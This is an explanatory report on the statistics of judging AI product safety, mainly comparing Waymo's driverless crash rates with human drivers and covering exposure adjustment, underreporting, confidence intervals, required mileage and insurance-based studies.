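Often nobody outside the company knows how much people use the product. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, and according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Without mileage, a list of crashes can't show which company is safer. For example, a company with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has a lower crash rate (2 per million miles) than one with 20 crashes in 4 million miles (5 per million). Espeland (2026), presenting NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 reported crashes, accordingly noted that "no safety claims are being made". Lists of chatbot incidents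 likewise don't include the number of conversations.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a deployed AI product with more users may collect more failures without being less reliable. They add that the company usually holds the best data on use and also has an interest in the result.

Even when crash and mileage figures are both public, dividing miles by crashes can mislead. Tesla calculates miles per collision, the form that Scanlon and colleagues advise against. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts crashes per mile by 50% if the starting point is 250,000 miles, but by only 25% if it is 750,000.

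### Matching the mix of conditions

Some miles are more dangerous than others. In this invented example, people and an AI car drive on the same two kinds of road but in different proportions.

| Road | Human miles (millions) | Human crashes | Human crashes per million miles | AI miles (millions) | AI crashes | AI crashes per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 40 | 40 | 1.0 | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
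| Busy roads | 60 | 240 | 4.0 | 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| All roads | 100 | 280 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.71 |

Overall, the AI car seems 29% safer than human drivers. But on quiet streets it crashes 25% more often than they do, and the same is true on busy roads. It looks safer only because it does 80% of its driving on quiet streets, where people do 40% of theirs. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

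The remedy is to work out how often people would have crashed if they had driven the AI car's mix of roads. This is called standardisation, and the formula is:

standardised baseline rate = (m₁ × r₁ + m₂ × r₂ + …) ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Here m₁ is the AI product's use in one set of conditions, r₁ is the baseline's rate of harm in those conditions, and the other terms cover the remaining conditions. In the example, the standardised human rate is (8 × 1 + 2 × 4) ÷ 10 = 1.6 crashes per million miles. The AI car's rate is 2.0, so the rate ratio is 1.25.

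A transport ministry that wants to know what would happen if the AI car took over all driving should instead apply the car's rates to the mix of roads that people drive on. Both calculations give 1.25 here because the car's rate is 1.25 times the human rate on both kinds of road. If the car were better than people on quiet streets and worse on busy roads, the two answers would differ.

Adjusting for conditions can also favour the AI product. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo employees, applied the formula to 21.9 million of the company's driverless miles. The study divided three counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and weighted the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's mileage there. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars drove a larger share of their miles in crash-prone areas than people did, so the adjustment raised the human baseline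 by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. A rise of 47% would turn an unadjusted rate ratio of 0.50 into 0.34. The adjustment raised the baseline by 12% to 20% in the county around Phoenix, and its effect in Los Angeles ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase.

Standardisation requires data on the baseline's harm and use in every set of conditions, and the data on use are often missing. Chen and colleagues could adjust for time of day only in San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016, and they couldn't adjust for place and time together. The mix of conditions also changes as a service expands, so researchers have to keep recalculating the baseline.

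### Correcting for unreported crashes

Another correction accounts for unrecorded harm. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a US government study (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), estimates that drivers don't report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. To estimate the true numbers, researchers multiply the police count of property-damage crashes by 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.40) and the count of injury crashes by about 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68).

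Suppose an AI car has 3 property-damage crashes and 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, and its maker reports them all. For human drivers, police records show 2 property-damage crashes and 1 injury crash over the same distance. The ratios of the AI rate to the human rate are then 1.5 for property damage and 0.8 for injuries. Correcting for crashes missing from police records raises the human rates to 5 and 1.47 and lowers the ratios to 0.6 and 0.54, so the AI car's property-damage rate goes from 50% above the human rate to 40% below it.

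The corrected rate ratio is the uncorrected ratio multiplied by the share of the baseline's harm that is recorded and divided by the share of the AI product's harm that is recorded. The correction doesn't change the ratio if these shares are equal, and it makes the AI product look worse if a larger share of its harm than of the baseline's goes unrecorded.

Whether the AI car appears safer than people can depend on the estimate of unreported crashes. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* found in 2010 that about 30% of all crashes went unreported, while a 1981 survey had put the figure at 47%. Most of the crashes in both surveys involved only property damage. If we used 30% instead of 60%, the AI car's ratio for property damage would be 1.05, slightly worse than people, while 47% would give a ratio of 0.80, clearly better.

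Teoh and colleagues point out that this correction assumes the crashes people don't report resemble the minor crashes that companies report, which is doubtful. In an analysis of Waymo's crashes that Scanlon and colleagues cite, about half changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph, and few drivers would mention contact that slight even in a survey. Researchers who apply the correction after removing the AI car's trivial crashes also risk correcting for the same difference twice.

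Comparisons of deaths and serious injuries largely avoid the problem of underreporting, because Blincoe and colleagues find that unreported injury crashes tend to involve only minor or moderate injuries. But they include far fewer events.

### What each study design controls for

Some study designs remove a source of confounding that others leave in.

| Design | What it controls for | What it can't control for |
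|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI | On average, every difference between the groups, recorded or not | Differences between the trial and ordinary use; later versions of the product |
| AI on against AI off in the same product | The product's other equipment, often its user, and the way it records harm | People's choice of when to use the AI; skills they have lost by relying on it |
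| Matched products with and without the AI | The features that researchers match, such as model and age | Other differences between the people who use each product |
| Insurance claims | Differences in reporting to the police | Harm that nobody claims for; errors in estimated use |
| Before and after the AI arrives | Features of a place and its people that stay the same | Anything else that changes at the same time |

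A ride-hailing app could run a trial that randomly assigns each customer a driverless or a human-driven car. The two groups of trips would then have similar routes, hours and weather. But serious harm is so rare with many products that none might occur in a trial of affordable size.

Tesla says the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" is between its own cars with the driving software on and with it off, partly because the same equipment records both. Owners choose where to use the software, which can skew the comparison. The comparison also needs a rule for crashes just after a person takes over. NHTSA requires a report if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. A company that counted only crashes with the software on at impact could blame some of the software's failures on the driver.

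Researchers have long used matching to study safety equipment. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which cars with collision warnings and automatic braking rear-ended other vehicles half as often as the same models without them, though buyers who choose such equipment may be more careful drivers. Chen and Shladover matched by type of work, comparing driverless taxis in San Francisco with Uber drivers in the same city. But the human data came from 2020 and the driverless data from 2022 and 2023, and Chen and Shladover judged the samples too small to show which was safer.

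Insurance claims include many crashes that the police never hear about. But Chen and Shladover note that an early insurance study of Waymo had to estimate how far insured people drove. If they drove 10% farther than estimated, the study overstated the human claim rate by 10%.

A change in reporting rules can easily distort a before-and-after study. In June 2025 NHTSA raised its crash-reporting threshold for automated vehicles, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. Reported crashes per mile would drop after that date even if the cars drove as before. Comparing the drop with the change over the same period in places that didn't get the product would remove trends common to both, but not the effect of a rule that applies only to the AI product.

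### Comparisons that need no mileage

Researchers without mileage data can still compare the mix of crash types, as Jang did, to see whether crashes involving an automated vehicle differ in kind from other crashes.

Jang started with companies' reports to NHTSA up to August 2026 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and other unsuitable cases, which left 2,450 crashes. The human baseline, a national sample of police-reported crashes, ended in 2024, so the comparison used the 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024. Of these, 456 or 576 were driverless, depending on whether cars with a remote operator count as driverless. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes into standard types based on the companies' descriptions. Because companies also report trivial crashes, Jang tried several definitions of a crash worth reporting to the police and accepted only differences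 that appeared under all of them.

Two differences between driverless and human crashes passed the test. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving only one vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. Under one definition, reversing crashes seemed to make up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, but this excess disappeared when Jang stopped counting a tow of the automated vehicle as a sign of severity.

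A type of crash can make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' and still happen more often per mile. The ratio of the two groups' rates for that type is the ratio of its shares multiplied by the ratio of their overall crash rates. If the share of turning crashes were 0.4 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, but driverless cars crashed three times as often per mile overall, driverless cars would have 1.2 times as many turning crashes per mile.

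Jang also used quasi-induced exposure, which estimates exposure (how much a type of car is on the road) from the crashes themselves. In a rear-end crash, the car in front is often there by chance, so the number of times other drivers hit a type of car from behind can serve as a measure of its exposure. For human drivers, the ratio of striking cars to struck cars is 1. For driverless cars, it was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one striking car for every eight struck.

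This method assumes that the AI doesn't affect how often other drivers hit the car. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a Waymo paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, called the approach "likely ill-suited" to driverless cars. The software controls all of the driving, so it is hard to find a type of crash that it doesn't affect. If it braked abruptly, for example, more drivers would hit the car from behind, and the method would make the car look safer than it is.

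Waymo's published mileage allows a rough check. Teoh and colleagues found that its driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and that other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. The assumption that both groups are rear-ended equally often per mile was therefore wrong for Waymo, and it made the cars look worse than they were. Quasi-induced exposure would give a ratio of 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15, close to Jang's figure, but the actual per-mile ratio was 0.09.

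Jang's results mostly describe Waymo, which had 79% of the driverless crashes under the wider definition and nearly all of them under the narrower one. The crash types assigned by the language model matched the reports' coded data only 74% of the time. For single-vehicle crashes, its errors made the difference look smaller than it was. The coded data couldn't identify turning crashes directly, and a rough check without the model supported the finding about them in only some versions of the analysis.

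Another weakness is that the companies wrote the descriptions. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the coded data showed the automated vehicle striking the other vehicle, so Jang used the coded data for the rear-end comparison.

The finding on turns seems to contradict an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which found automated vehicles about twice as likely as human drivers to crash when turning. But the earlier study included vehicles with driver assistance and matched crashes by conditions, and Jang considers the two results not directly comparable.

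### The RAVE checklist

Scanlon and colleagues wrote the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist after researchers from industry, insurance and universities met in January 2024. Its 15 recommendations are for studies of crashes that have already happened, and most of the specific items under them are "required" or "recommended", where the data allow.

Researchers comparing automated vehicles with human drivers must adjust for differences in how crashes are reported, use the same units for both, and account for uncertainty. Where the right method is unclear, they should make choices that underestimate the automated vehicles' safety. They must name their data sources and dates, say where the vehicles drove and whether a person was supervising, and describe the method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They must also discuss likely biases and draw conclusions only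 about the question they studied, which means, for example, that a study of all injuries can't support a claim about deaths.

Adjusting for differences in exposure, such as road type, is only "recommended", which seems too weak. In the two-road example, a researcher could skip the adjustment, mention the possible bias, as required, and still publish a rate ratio of 0.71 for a car that was worse on both roads.

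The checklist also doesn't require researchers to choose the baseline before they see the results. In their later paper, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend publishing baselines before the product has been used much and setting the study period in advance. With more data, researchers can make more comparisons and have more chances to pick a flattering one.

Most of these requirements would suit any AI product. A study of a hospital tool should report which version was tested, in which hospitals, and whether a clinician checked the output. It should count harm to patients the same way with and without the tool, and researchers shouldn't assume that fewer minor errors mean fewer deaths. The rules about crashed vehicles and airbags apply only to vehicles.

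Products that a person supervises need an extra rule for counting harm that happens as control passes between the person and the software. Scanlon and colleagues leave this problem out of the checklist. Harm from chatbots is even harder to count, because a chatbot company usually can't see what people do after they close the app, whereas a driverless taxi's sensors record a collision.

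## How much evidence a comparison needs

Even when researchers count harm and use fairly on both sides, luck can make two equally safe products look different or hide a real difference. Luck matters more when the harm is rare. A company whose cars have driven a million miles without killing anyone has almost no evidence about how often they kill people, because American traffic averages about 90 million miles per death.

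### Telling a difference from luck

Statisticians often describe rare harm with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If a product causes λ events per mile and drives n miles, the expected number of events is μ = λ × n. The chance of seeing exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

When the expected number of events, μ, is 3, there is a 5% chance of no events, a 22% chance of exactly three and an 8% chance of six or more. The same fleet could therefore have no events one year and six the next without any change in how it drives.

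Researchers therefore work backwards from the count to the values of μ that could plausibly have produced it. Suppose they saw three events. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the μ at which three or more events would have a 2.5% chance, which is 0.62. The upper end is the μ at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, which is 8.77. If the model holds, intervals calculated this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. A common shortcut, the normal approximation, would give an interval from −0.4 to 6.4, which includes negative values that are impossible for a number of crashes.

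Chance affects both injury counts in a rate ratio. Suppose an AI product injures 6 people and the baseline injures 20 over the same amount of use, for a rate ratio of 0.30. If the true ratio is R, each of the 26 injuries has a probability of R ÷ (1 + R) of coming from the AI product. Six out of 26 is consistent with a probability from 9% to 44%, which means a true rate ratio from 0.10 to 0.77. The AI product is probably safer, but it might prevent anywhere from 23% to 90% of the baseline's injuries.

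If the baseline has thousands of events, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the AI product's count. Waymo illustrates this on its safety data page using the example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles. In that example, once the human baseline passes 100 million miles, more human driving barely narrows the confidence interval. So the gap between Waymo's mileage and the trillions of miles that Americans drive is not a reason to doubt its results.

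### Miles without a death

The calculation is simplest when no events have occurred. If the expected number of events is μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. After n miles without an event, researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ n events per mile. This is called the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million, the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower.

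Showing a particular improvement takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the car's true, lower rate, the number of miles needed is roughly:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.842 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, the study needs about 11 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance, and the car about 99. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, but a study of that size would miss the improvement half the time.

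| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a lower rate | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo collected its miles after release, while members of the public rode in its cars and shared the roads with them.

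*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million figure without that approximation, and the inaccuracy hardly matters when a study expects 99 deaths. It does matter when the improvement is large. For a car that prevents 90% of deaths, the formula gives 70 million miles, but human drivers would cause less than one death on average over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that the car is safer.

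An exact calculation gives more sensible figures. Human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average over 578 million miles, so a fleet that caused two or fewer would show a lower death rate with 95% confidence. A fleet that prevents 80% of deaths has an 87% chance of passing that test. Large improvements can therefore be shown in far fewer miles than small ones, but it still takes hundreds of millions.

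Simulation can produce rare events faster. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated traffic in which dangerous situations are much more common than on real roads, then corrected for the difference. For example, if a simulator makes sudden cut-ins 1,000 times as common, a crash that follows one counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction works only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. The paper estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving program, crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

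### Waymo's deaths and serious injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. Using the 2024 death rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles lowers the requirement to 252 million, which Waymo has passed. But both requirements apply only if nobody has died over those miles.

At least two crashes involving driverless Waymo cars had killed someone by then. *Waymo Crash Data*, a page on a law firm's website, lists one in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. It calls this the only one, but Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes another from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car. (In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and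 he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That was after the period that the mileage covers.)

Waymo may not have been to blame for these deaths, but researchers have to count them because the human baseline also includes deaths in crashes that other people caused. The national rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With two deaths, the distance Waymo needs to show a lower rate rises from 275 million miles to 578 million. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be anywhere from a twelfth of the national rate to more than twice it. Even that comparison is rough, since the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

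The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94.82%. These figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. The figures for individual cities also total three, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

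The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing the count and its interval by 58 gives a rate ratio of 0.05, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.15. If the baseline is right, Waymo's cars have 85% to 99% fewer of these crashes, and luck can't plausibly explain the gap.

The interval doesn't account for crashes missing from the count. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and if it can't get a report before publication, it marks the crash as "unknown". If three serious crashes were missing for this reason, the rate ratio would double to 0.10 and the upper end of the interval would rise to 0.23. About 40 would have to be missing for the upper end to reach 1.

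Missing reports could also explain some of Waymo's recent results. Its figures through December 2025 imply 3 serious crashes against 38 expected, and those through March 2026 imply 3 against 50. The count didn't rise as Waymo added 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes. Some police reports may not have arrived, the cars may have improved, or Waymo may have been lucky. At its earlier rate, it would have had a 17% chance of going that far without a serious crash.

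### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equally safe

A difference between two products is statistically significant if luck alone would rarely produce one that large. A study can fail to find a significant difference because it is too small, so the lack of one doesn't prove that a new product is as safe as the old one, though companies sometimes present it as proof.

Suppose a hospital's usual way of prioritising patients seriously harms 2 in every 1,000, and an AI tool doubles that to 4. A trial that randomly assigns 1,000 patients to each method has less than a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant increase in harm. About a quarter of the time, the AI group will have no more harmed patients than the other group. If three patients are harmed in each group, the rate ratio is 1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 7.5. The trial would need about 12,000 patients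 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof. Before the study starts, researchers choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept. They conclude that the new product is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. With a margin of 1.25, an interval from 0.90 to 1.15 passes. An interval from 0.13 to 7.5 fails, so an inconclusive result from a small study doesn't count as evidence of safety. Researchers used this design in a large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography.

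The margin largely determines the size of the study. If the AI tool and the usual method each harmed 2 in 1,000 patients, showing that the tool was no more than twice as harmful would take about 65 harmed patients, or 33,000 patients in total. Showing that it was no more than 25% worse would take about 630 harmed patients, or 315,000 in total, which is more than most hospitals could include in a trial.

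Kalra and Paddock note that a non-inferiority test could reduce the mileage needed for cars if the public would accept a slightly worse driver but expected a better one. By their formula, a car that is really 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show that it was no more than 10% worse, compared with the 11 billion needed to show that it was safer.

Statistics can't determine how much extra harm is acceptable. A 25% margin might be reasonable for bruises if the product has other benefits, but unreasonable for deaths. If each new product is tested only against the one before it, the margins can add up, as small differences can across successive medical devices.

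Careless research makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, although it makes it harder to show that an AI tool is better. If half the doctors in the AI group ignore the tool, for example, the two groups get more similar care and their results move closer together.

### Software updates and new roads

All these calculations assume that the product and its conditions stay the same, but companies keep changing their software. If Waymo had divided its 271 million miles evenly among 50 software versions, each would have driven 5.4 million. By the rule of three, a version with no deaths over that distance might still have a death rate 50 times that of human drivers.

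Treating every version as a new product discards too much evidence, since many updates change little. Waymo combines all its versions, arguing that smaller samples would have less statistical power and that researchers have long grouped versions of safety equipment. It also points out that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. But a combined figure can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles with a rate ratio of 0.05, and then an update makes it only as safe as human drivers. After another 10 million miles, the combined ratio would rise only to 0.09.

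Expanding to new conditions causes a similar problem. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too little on freeways. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymo cars reportedly entered closed or active freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco, according to *Waymo Driver*, a page in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI failures. This was hard to predict from the hundreds of millions of miles Waymo's cars had driven on city streets.

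A product can also mistakenly leave its operating domain, the conditions it was designed for. According to Understanding AI, a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

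### Failures that happen together

The Poisson model also assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely. This is roughly true of human drivers but less true of a fleet running the same software, because one fault or outside event can affect many cars. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The 13 cars in the freeway construction zones, for example, seem to have had the same flaw. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over it, Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

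Suppose a fleet injures 10 people a year in ordinary crashes, where human drivers would injure 20. Once every ten years on average, a faulty update injures 150 people in a day. The fleet's long-run average is then 25 injuries a year, which is worse than the human drivers' 20. But there is a 74% chance that no such update will happen in the first three years. The record would then show about 30 injuries, compared with 60 for human drivers, a rate ratio of 0.5 with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.71. The fleet would wrongly look clearly safer than human drivers, even with no error in the calculation.

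A larger fleet collects more miles and more ordinary crashes each year, but it doesn't provide evidence about faulty updates any faster. After three years without a faulty update, the rule of three implies that such disasters might still happen as often as once a year.

In 2024 Koopman and Widen warned that a large power cut, an overloaded mobile network or a botched update could affect hundreds of automated cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

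Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many sent requests at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Testing one car at one dark light would probably not have revealed this problem, because it arose only when many cars needed the same few workers.

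The stalled cars in San Francisco mainly caused delays, but a similar failure can be dangerous at higher speeds. In early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seemed to result. China doesn't publish crash data, so outsiders can't include these crashes in a crash rate.

### Discounting old evidence

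Insurers can't wait for billions of miles, because they have to set a price before a fleet enters a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, proposes a way to decide how much the old evidence should count. It starts from credibility theory, a century-old approach in insurance:

estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

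The credibility weight, Z, ranges from 0 to 1 and increases with the miles driven in a city and with how much true crash rates vary between cities. Jang applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes of all severities in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The average rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles. Phoenix had a rate of 2.90 over about 47 million miles and a weight of 0.46, which raised its estimate to 4.37. Austin had a rate of 10.15 over about 7 million miles and a weight of only 0.12, which lowered its estimate to 6.12.

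Austin's high rate may partly result from underestimated mileage. Waymo doesn't publish mileage for that exact period, so Jang divided an estimated total among cities by their share of all past miles, which understates the mileage of a fast-growing service. Waymo reports that its cars drove 10.3 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026 alone.

A new city has no record, so Jang's model gives more weight to evidence from similar cities. A machine-learning program rates how similar cities are from their roads, population and records of human crashes. For example, Boston scored 0.87 for similarity to San Francisco, and Denver scored 0.76 for similarity to Austin. The model predicts a wider range of rates for a new city that is less like the old ones. It also adjusts separately for each software version, so experience with one version counts only partly towards another.

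The resulting predictions are very uncertain. For Miami, the middle estimate was 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold range. A first million miles without a crash would lower the middle estimate to 0.30, and three crashes would raise it to 2.13. In Denver, where the interval was narrower, the middle estimate would move less, from 0.98 to 0.65 with no crashes or 1.76 with three.

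The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver also look too low. They range from 0.68 to 1.18, but no city in the data had a rate below 2.90. This is probably because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the software adjustment. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, that adjustment multiplies the rate by about six, which would raise the three estimates to between 4 and 7. An insurer that used the published figures might charge far too little.

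Jang tested the model by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Allowing for differences between cities worked far better than assuming that they all had the same rate, but adding the similarity scores did not improve the predictions further. Simulations that assumed the scores were right suggested that it would take about twelve cities to show reliably that they helped. Jang acknowledges that the scores may miss hazards peculiar to automated cars, such as construction zones.

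## Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has offered the public driverless rides since 2020, first in Phoenix and later in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Its cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and outside researchers who counted crashes differently reached the same conclusion. The estimated reduction ranges from 68% for crashes of the kind people report to the police to 95% for crashes with a serious injury.

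### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo that covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For the human baseline, they used police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas. They counted every crash, whoever caused it, and sorted them into 11 types.

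Waymo had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). Pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle and single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also significantly less common, and no type of crash was significantly more common.

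Waymo uses the same method to keep a running total on its safety page. Its figures through June 2026, covering 271.3 million driverless miles, imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers. That is an 82% reduction, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85%. Airbags went off in about 80 crashes, compared with 437 expected for human drivers, also an 82% reduction. Serious injuries fell by 95%, but that estimate is much less precise because it is based on only three crashes.

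Most of Waymo's remaining crashes are hard for a careful driver to avoid. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 reported and 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. A car can avoid most intersection crashes by obeying traffic lights and watching every direction at once, but it can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it.

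### Insurance claims and newer cars

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re worked together on *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), which counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. In a liability claim, someone else asks the driver's insurer to pay for damage or injury. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, according to Jang's paper on insurance pricing. These were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas, which implies that people would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over that distance.

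Two injury claims is a small number, but luck alone can't explain the gap between two and the baseline of 25. If that baseline is right, the 95% interval for the reduction in injury claims is about 71% to 99%. Insurers have to estimate how far their customers drive, but that estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of eight to erase the reduction in property claims.

The study also tested whether Waymo benefits from a risk subsidy, in which modern brakes and other equipment make up for worse driving. It compared Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These drivers had about 15% to 20% fewer claims than drivers overall, so Waymo's advantage shrank, but only slightly, to 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap. The test is imperfect because people who buy new cars may differ from other drivers,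 and nobody has data on ordinary people driving Waymo's own cars.

### The insurance institute's check

The main outside check is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo's researchers adjust the human figures upward to account for unreported crashes. The IIHS researchers instead removed the company-reported crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported.

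The study began with 1,692 records from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. Another 239 were excluded because the car wasn't on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event wasn't what most people would call a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on the car. Two more had incomplete descriptions, which left 736 crashes.

The three researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. A person who complained of pain but then left the scene usually didn't make a crash reportable. At least two researchers had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. To be cautious, they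 included the maybes, for a total of 159 crashes, or 22% of the 736.

Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 crashes, Cruise's in 50, Zoox's in 10 and other companies' in 10. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies didn't publish the necessary mileage. Waymo's published mileage covers only driverless operation, so the researchers excluded 25 Waymo crashes in which a test driver was supervising. That left 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

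The results varied widely by city. The rates below come from the study, and the intervals are calculated from its counts.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11–0.63) |
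| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42–0.96) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.13–3.7) |

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result provides almost no evidence about safety because Waymo had only two crashes there, and human drivers would have had 1.9. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

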